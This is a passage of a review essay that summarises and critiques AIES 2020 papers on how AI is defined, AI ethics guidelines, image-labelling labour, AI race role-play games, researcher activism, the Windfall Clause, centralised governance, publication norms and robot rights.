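Zhang and Dafoe told their respondents that AI meant computer systems doing what usually requires human intelligence. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) found that AI researchers tend to prefer another kind of definition. Krafft and Young's team sorted definitions with a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The scheme separates definitions that compare machines with people from those that compare them with an ideal of correct reasoning or success at a goal. It also separates definitions that concern how a machine thinks from those that concern only what it does.

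The team surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and another 86 in July, mostly through mailing lists. The first group largely agreed on what counts as AI. Most included Siri (93%), automated license plate readers (80%) and software that compares booking photos (74%), but not binoculars. They disagreed substantially only about the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Just 18 people wrote a definition, and 72% of those definitions appealed to an ideal, but this figure is weak evidence because two coders agreed on only 56% of the definitions before discussion. The second survey is better evidence because everyone had to choose between sample definitions; 65% chose an ideal-based one.

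For the policy side, Krafft and colleagues took 40 English-language documents from an inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the rest, 57% compared machines with people. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' definitions.

The two groups do seem to define AI differently, though the policy figure is a narrow majority of a small set of documents. Krafft and colleagues inferred that policy may overemphasize future technology at the expense of systems already in use. Their data don't support this well, because they coded how each document defined AI but not which problems it discussed. A definition that mentions people can also cover present technology. One of their own examples, from the Alan Turing Institute, defines AI as making computers do things that require intelligence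 when people do them, which would include reading license plates. They also found that 83% of researchers considered oppression and discrimination relevant to AI research and development, while 42% said the same of existential threats, but these figures don't show policymakers' priorities.

Another paper from the conference provides some evidence against the inference. In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) examined a larger set of such documents and reported that most of them warned about inequality and similar harms. Krafft and colleagues had a stronger case for a narrower point, that officials won't apply a law on AI to a system if they don't know the law covers it. Some of the team had found in earlier research that city employees did not think of license plate readers as AI.

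They proposed using the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. This definition covers license plate readers and makes clear that people set the goals. The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in a 2023 revision, and the European Union's AI Act uses a definition close to the revised one.

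### Why organizations publish AI ethics documents

Schiff and colleagues collected 88 documents published from 2016 to July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies produced 50, companies 20 and non-governmental organizations 18. Most of the governments were rich, as were the companies, and the team worried that poorer countries would be harmed by strategies written elsewhere. India warned in its strategy that automation might move customer service work back to wealthier countries, and Mexico warned of the same for manufacturing. Anita Gurumurthy made a similar but less concrete complaint in her keynote.

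The main contribution is a list of six motives, grouped in pairs by what the organization wants, whom it is trying to change, and how it wants to be seen.

| Motive | Example |
|---|---|
| Social responsibility | A 294-page engineering guide on human rights and well-being from the professional body IEEE |
| Competitive advantage | China's 2017 plan, which treats AI as a field of international competition |
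| Planning inside the organization | A U.S. research plan that calls for a framework to carry it out |
| Intervention outside it | A Microsoft book that urges patience over regulation |
| Appearing responsible | None named |
| Appearing to lead | Malta's description of itself as "the Ultimate AI launchpad" |

Several of these motives can lie behind a single document. A company may sincerely want to prevent harm while also hoping to forestall a strict law and get good press. The list is useful mainly because what counts as success depends on the motive. For example, a code of ethics that changes nothing inside a company may still be very effective publicity, even though it has failed as planning.

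Schiff and colleagues admitted that they had no systematic way to infer motives, a limitation that matters most for the blank in the table. Critics of "ethics washing" would most like to know whether a company only wants to *look* responsible, and the company's own text is unlikely to reveal this. The team suggested some outward signs of seriousness, such as references to specific laws, detailed recommendations, and a willingness to accept costly outside scrutiny. These are more practical to use than motives because readers can check them.

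The coding was still under way in 2020. The finished study covered 112 documents from 25 countries, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). The study found meaningful differences between the public, private and non-governmental sectors, although other studies had suggested that a global consensus was emerging.

### Who decides what a picture shows

Few ethics codes reach the people who label training data. *Biased Priorities, Biased Outcomes* (Kazimzade and Miceli, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of observation at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The proceedings contain only a one-page abstract, but *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) gives a much fuller account of what is evidently the same fieldwork, from June and July 2019.

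Both companies hire people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighborhoods, and paid them the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and around 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East, who were paid per picture. The interviews also included managers at labeling firms in Iraq, Kenya and India, and staff at a Berlin company that uses labeled images.

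In one Sofia project, workers outlined the damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client, then classified its type and severity. The client supplied the categories, the instructions and the software. The man who briefed the other workers and checked their work didn't know what the pictures were for, and had not asked. When workers labelled images differently, the company called people in for "alignment meetings" to make everyone see the images the same way. A team in Buenos Aires had unusual freedom in a test project, where a potential client asked them to count vehicles at a gas station and invent the categories themselves. They soon argued over whether an SUV is a car and whether an ambulance needs its own category, and several worried about what the client wanted.

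Kazimzade and Miceli identified three corporate priorities behind such scenes:

- **Profit.** Short deadlines leave no time for methods that might prevent bias.
- **Standardization.** Workers fit the data to the client's product, even when the categories are crude.
- **Opacity.** The client's criteria prevail, and confidentiality usually hides them.

They recommended documenting who made each decision and why, training workers on the harms AI can cause, and government rules for both private and public organizations.

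The observations are convincing evidence that individual workers at these companies had little room to act on their own prejudices, which much research on biased labels had treated as the cause. They are weaker evidence about biased outcomes, since the researchers did not compare labels made under different deadlines or instructions, or test the resulting models. Standard labels are probably what a good dataset of dented cars needs, and the argument matters more where the categories apply to people. Non-disclosure agreements also kept client details out of print, many of the interviewees in Sofia spoke limited English, and the two companies were among those most open to being studied.

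### Playing out the future

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game that puts players in the position of leaders. They had developed it over two years and run it at more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants. In the early, unstructured version, players chose their own roles and could try almost anything, while a facilitator decided what happened. A game had four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. One session with three players ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public living on a basic income, reports that someone had built human-level AI of doubtful safety, and China preparing a small city on Mars.

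The later version has eight fixed roles: the American and Chinese presidents, their defense chiefs, and the chief executives and AI lab heads of Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the players negotiate, then choose public and private actions. Each organization has a limited stock of AI "talent" to assign to research or products, and rolls one die for each unit it assigns. Success unlocks further technologies on a branching chart. A "world chaos" score tracks instability. Afterwards, the facilitator reveals what was hidden and the players argue about whether events were plausible.

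In the early patterns that Avin and colleagues reported, players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. They also reported that good outcomes for everyone often required cooperation on safety, which was easier to achieve if it began early or if a common threat appeared.

These are plausible lessons, but the designers wrote the rules that decide which outcomes are good and what causes chaos. If the rules make unsafe technology dangerous to everyone, cooperation will look necessary. The unstructured games also depended on the facilitator's beliefs. Avin and colleagues didn't report how often each outcome occurred, had played the structured version only a few times, and noted that most players knew little about what a technology executive or lab head does. Thirty sessions therefore can't show how likely any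 future is, though they can reveal a possibility that nobody had considered or show a player how hard it is to hold back while a rival may be working in secret.

The team cited experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined the other side's view. These experiments are decent evidence for role-play in disputes between known parties, but weaker evidence for role-play about technologies that don't yet exist. The designers also conceded that they had left out people without power and sped up technical progress so that it would happen in a recognizable political world. Progress since 2020 has made that faster pace look less artificial. The game continues as Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues studied at greater length in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

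### When the talent refuses

In the game, talent always works on the projects that executives assign. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines cases from 2013 to 2019 in which AI researchers and employees refused to cooperate. The best known concerns Project Maven, a U.S. Defense Department program. After Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In another case, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a center it ran with an arms company. The university soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons.

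Belfield explained these successes with two theories. One is about epistemic communities, which are networks of recognized experts who share beliefs about their field and want the same policies. These groups have the most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, and when they are more united than their opponents. AI researchers read the same papers, went to the same few conferences and had strong norms of responsibility, so an open letter could quickly gather thousands of signatures.

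The other theory concerns bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses to agree, and to withstand the harm to yourself. AI companies could not easily replace their specialists. Estimates of the world's supply ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, and newcomers could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Someone who resigned could soon find another job, while the employer lost skills it needed to keep its products running. The culture among AI workers made the threat of resignation believable. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers overall. But few AI workers had unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet.

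Belfield's cases are a selection of prominent ones, and the account includes a counterexample. Employees at several large technology companies wrote letters in 2018 opposing work for American immigration agencies, with no clear success. They too had scarce skills and a shared culture, so those two things can't be enough for success.

Belfield expected the window of influence to shrink as the issues became familiar and more partisan, though he made no firm forecast. He left open whether the supply of trained people would catch up with demand and whether a larger community would stay united.

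Events in 2025 suggest that the staff's gains were less secure than they looked. In February Google dropped the pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it had made after the Maven protest. Microsoft fired several employees who protested against its business with the Israeli military. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. That fits Belfield's point that companies with a public reputation are vulnerable to bad press, but the effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of the reporting. The dismissals suggest that Microsoft thought it could manage without those employees. Belfield's "AI community" included both leading researchers and ordinary engineers, and scarcity protects the researchers much better.

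His discussion of talent also assumed that the replacements would be human. The more programming a company's own models can do, the less the company loses when a programmer leaves.

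## Arguments about institutions, publication and long-term priorities

### A promise made before the money arrives

A contract might hold a company to its public promises even if employees lose the power to do so. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies legally commit to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that only a transformative advance in AI could produce them. They worried that such an advance could put many people out of work while most of the gains went to a few shareholders. The commitment has to come early, while companies think such profits are unlikely and so lose little by promising part of them.

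The obligation depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) gave illustrative rates and a worked example in a longer report with the same title. In the example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

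| Slice of profit, as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company owes about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. When the report appeared, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, and the report identified no company in history that would have reached the 20% rate.

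Directors of an American company must act in its interest, and half a trillion dollars a year is hard to justify as a way to build goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues answered that courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. They assumed a 1% chance of the 2060 profits, with the same payment every year afterwards, and discounted future payments at 10% a year. On those assumptions the promise costs about $650 million today, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were a reasonable payment when the company was worth about $100 million, though they eventually brought him over $5.3 billion.

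Their formula discounts future payments slightly too heavily, and the usual method gives about $1.1 billion. The bigger weakness is that the defense works only while the windfall is distant and improbable. If a company saw a 10% chance of owing the same yearly sum starting in ten years, its promise would cost roughly $200 billion today, which directors would struggle to justify. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

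It may be harder still to make a company pay. The report addresses several kinds of evasion. For example, the contract could cover subsidiaries, and selling the technology to an outsider would not help a company because the price would count as profit. But *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an essay by a law student, argues that under English law a company might simply break the contract. If the dispute arises before the windfall, a judge may consider the lost money too speculative and award little. The court may also refuse to make the company keep its promise, for instance if the other side gave nothing in return. The company then has a choice between certainly paying the full sum and possibly paying some of it. The essay suggests letting an agreed panel of experts set the damages, or promising unique shares instead of money because courts are more willing to order a company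 to hand those over, though its author did not think any of these fixes was foolproof.

Critics could also argue that elected governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax might be better overall, but thought a few companies would be easier to persuade than a political majority. A windfall clause could also send money abroad, which most taxes don't do. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 wouldn't do so either. According to Prospect, it would make AI companies pay a 50% levy in shares to the U.S. government.

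Companies have some reason to sign a windfall clause voluntarily. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used a mathematical model of a race between developers and found that a clause agreed before anyone had a clear lead could, in theory, guarantee safety and raise every company's expected payoff. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (October 2026) that Anthropic had pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits. Unlike a windfall clause, a gift of shares is worth something even if profits never become extreme.

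### One international body or many

A fund that pays out worldwide needs an institution that many countries trust, and AI had none. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, asked whether governments should create one central body or let many organizations each handle part of the problem. They treated this as a matter of degree, and looked for lessons in the history of other international agreements. Six considerations came out of it:

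| Consideration | Favors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements make it costly for states to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, but 125 countries needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986 |
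| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, while campaigners left a slow forum to get a ban on landmines |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but it took decades |

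A central body may be brittle, meaning that it can't adapt or that it falls under the influence of those it should regulate. Lobbyists need to win over only one institution, and if it fails in public, governments may lose faith in later and better proposals. A weak body that survives can be just as bad, because it takes the place of a better one. But a patchwork of institutions favors powerful states and companies, which can send people to every meeting and pick the forum they like best. Poorer countries, whose position Anita Gurumurthy had discussed in her keynote, often can't afford to do this.

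The trade-off between broad membership and strict rules is especially difficult for AI because the states that lead in the technology are also likely to resist strict rules, so a body that imposes them may lack its most important members. Cihon and colleagues thought smaller, separate treaties might avoid this problem, such as one on testing standards for autonomous weapons and another on legal responsibility for them. They were less convinced that AI is too varied for one regulator, since governments run environment ministries despite similar problems of definition. Negotiators would still have to agree on what the body covers, and Krafft's team had found that researchers and policymakers tend to define AI differently.

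They ended with two recommendations. Governments should centralize only if they can design the body well, with a manageable set of related issues and ways to revise its rules, because a bad central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, somebody should monitor whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they take up issues that nobody yet covers, such as AI-enabled cyberwarfare. The monitors could survey experts, map the links between institutions, and use software to check official documents for contradictions.

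This is sensible but leaves the main decision open, because Cihon and colleagues didn't say how much conflict, or how large a gap, would justify a central body. They raised a deeper objection themselves, that the obstacle may be rivalry between states, which no change of structure would remove. They acknowledged that the WTO may have been strong only because the United States supported it. There was already some evidence for this. In December 2019, two months before the conference, the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

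The patchwork has grown since, as they expected. The panel that Canada and France had proposed became the Global Partnership on AI, which later joined forces with the OECD. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025. In late 2026, no central body yet had the power to make and enforce rules for AI.

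### Whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the arguments for publishing software flaws also apply to AI research. In February 2019, OpenAI had withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Critics drew on computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish. They argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

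Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other anyway, or if they can't understand or use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore those skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

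Software flaws do well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw themselves. Mechanical locks do worse. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace each building's master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Knowing how to enrich uranium is of almost no use for protecting a city from nuclear weapons.

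Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembles the locks more than the software, because it can exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can fix with a patch. Criminals had recently exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, using an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive over the phone. Software that detects fake voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor phone calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles their detector missed were harder to detect from then on, unless the detector trained on many of them. Defenders often include companies such as Facebook, which have enough researchers to make the same discovery without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more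 harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. They left out the general benefits of open science, including the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing, and these could outweigh a loss of security. A more practical objection is that one group's restraint achieves little if another group publishes the same work. Two master's students at Brown University had copied GPT-2 and released their version partly to make that point. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is a reasonable basis for a professional norm, but it is less persuasive to a company whose rivals, perhaps in another country, don't accept the norm.

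The same framework applies to the current dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe noted that publishing an idea mostly helps capable groups that came close to finding it themselves, while publishing weights mostly helps people who can't afford to train a model. The second group has grown as training has become more expensive. Disclosing flaws works for software because developers can send users a fix. But a developer who finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model can't update the copies that people already have, and those who want to misuse it have no reason to install a fix. Defenders can also study and adapt the weights without anyone's permission. The U.S. Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed these considerations in 2024 and recommended that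 the government monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them for now.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

Much of the disagreement so far is about whether to plan for things that may never happen, such as a company that earns 2% of world product. People in AI ethics commonly described this as a split between "near-term" and "long-term" research. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, were the pair of speakers who found the split unhelpful. They thought it ran together four separate choices:

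- **Capabilities.** Does the research concern present AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts.** Does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects far in the future?
- **Certainty.** Are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity.** Does it consider effects of every size or mainly very large ones?

Each is a spectrum. For example, a project might study how face recognition could affect people's willingness to join protests over the next thirty years. It would concern long-term impacts of near-term capabilities, since today's systems can already pick a stranger out of a million photographs much of the time. It would be fairly speculative, because nobody knows how laws and habits will change. The effect could be large if it weakened democracy, though much smaller than human extinction. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits the project, so a funder looking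 for one or the other might pass over it. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that the long-term effects of fairly ordinary AI were neglected for this reason, and said that most of their own research was in that area.

The labels also caused people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that the real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Other disputes are moral, such as whether people alive today matter more than future generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say which of the four choices they meant and to state the beliefs behind their priorities.

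A skeptic might answer that the two camps are real and that better vocabulary won't reconcile them. Prunkl and Whittlestone admitted that the four choices tend to go together, because looking for the most extreme effects usually means accepting speculation. If money is limited, a clearer account of why two groups disagree doesn't decide who gets it, but it can make the argument more honest and reveal projects that both groups would support. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* also called the divide artificial and said it kept researchers from noticing relevant work by the other side. Faster progress has since made the labels even less useful, because problems of "advanced" AI are no longer necessarily distant.

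### Two attacks on familiar ideas

Prunkl and Whittlestone assumed that fears about superintelligent machines deserve consideration. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) asked where such fears come from. He called intelligence a "thick" concept, one used to praise as well as describe, and argued that powerful people have long used it to justify their power. Aristotle claimed that those who lack reason are slaves by nature. European empires later used a similar argument to defend conquest. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was inherited and explained success in life. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then took up intelligence testing. One of them, Carl Brigham, used tests of army recruits to rank races, and later created the SAT college admissions test. He eventually admitted that his analysis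 of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave suggested five ways in which this history still affects AI:

- People overrate intelligence compared with other virtues, as when a well-known open letter credited it with everything civilization has to offer.
- Fields that prize brilliance put off women and African Americans.
- People hope that cleverer tools will fix the climate, when they may need to consume less.
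- Commentators worry about lawyers' jobs more than about the poor, whom automated systems are likelier to harm.
- People who have absorbed the idea that the cleverer should rule find it natural to expect that a cleverer machine will enslave them.

He thought the last effect would be strongest among affluent white men, who have the most to lose if something else claims to be more intelligent.

The effect on diversity has the best evidence. Cave cited a study that found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members believe success requires raw talent. The other links are mostly plausible guesses, and he presented several of them as hypotheses. One now looks less convincing, because language models turned out to be good at writing and programming, so the attention to professional jobs looks better justified.

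Explaining where a fear comes from also doesn't show whether the fear is reasonable. The case for worrying about advanced AI requires only that a capable machine might pursue a goal its designers got wrong, like the factory robot in Turner and colleagues' paper. People can accept that case without believing that the intelligent have a right to rule. The history can even support the fear. *Warning intelligence not included* (2017), published by Cambridge University Press, cited Cave's earlier work on intelligence and domination as a reason to be wary of truly intelligent machines with autonomy. Cave's paper does not settle whether the fear is reasonable, and he took no position on the science of general intelligence. Others have taken up his more modest claim that researchers should notice the values built into the word "intelligence". *Making Intelligence* (2022) cites him and argues that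 ethical values enter into the definition of the benchmarks researchers use to measure machine intelligence.

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) thought both sides of the debate over robot rights made the mistake of treating a robot as the kind of being that could have rights or be denied them. Some philosophers had argued that a machine with the same sort of agency as a person should have the same rights. David Gunkel had added that people once denied rights to slaves and women by claiming they were less than human, so anyone who excludes robots should be careful. Joanna Bryson had taken the opposite view, that robots should be our slaves.

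Birhane and van Dijk based their argument on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies lived experience. On this view, a person is a living body, always involved with its surroundings and with other people. They rejected the idea that a mind is software that could run on any suitable hardware. Tools are part of a person's life, as a cane becomes part of how a blind person perceives the street, but they don't have such a life themselves. On this view, a robot is a complicated tool, so it can't be a victim. Birhane and van Dijk compared it to the actor in Stanley Milgram's experiments who pretended to suffer electric shocks. Some participants were badly shaken by what they believed they had done, but the actor was unharmed. Similarly, someone who plays at owning a robot slave may become a worse person without wronging the robot.

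They also argued that philosophers' discussions of imaginary machines draw attention away from real ones, which discriminate, collect data in people's homes and depend on badly paid workers like the image labelers in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In 2019 a delivery robot blocked a curb ramp and left a wheelchair user, Emily Ackerman, stuck in the road. They wrote that asking whether a ban would violate the robot's rights is "like protecting the gun instead of the victim".

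The harms are real, but the paper has no evidence that the debate on robot rights causes them or delays a remedy. A city can clear robots from its sidewalks without deciding what robots are. The paper's philosophical argument is also less secure than its tone suggests. Many philosophers of mind think that anything with the right physical organization would have experiences, whatever it was made of. Birhane and van Dijk said it wouldn't matter if they were wrong about future machines, because their skepticism would still do less harm than other people's optimism. That follows only if harm to a machine counts for nothing, which their opponents dispute. They also accepted that animals can have rights, but left animals outside the scope of the paper. A full defense would have to explain why a body like an animal's matters morally and a machine's never could.

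Birhane and van Dijk restated their case in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), written with Frank Pasquale, a keynote speaker at AIES 2020. Others have gone the opposite way. In 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a research program on the possible welfare of its language models. These models have no bodies, so on Birhane and van Dijk's account they are even weaker candidates for rights than robots.
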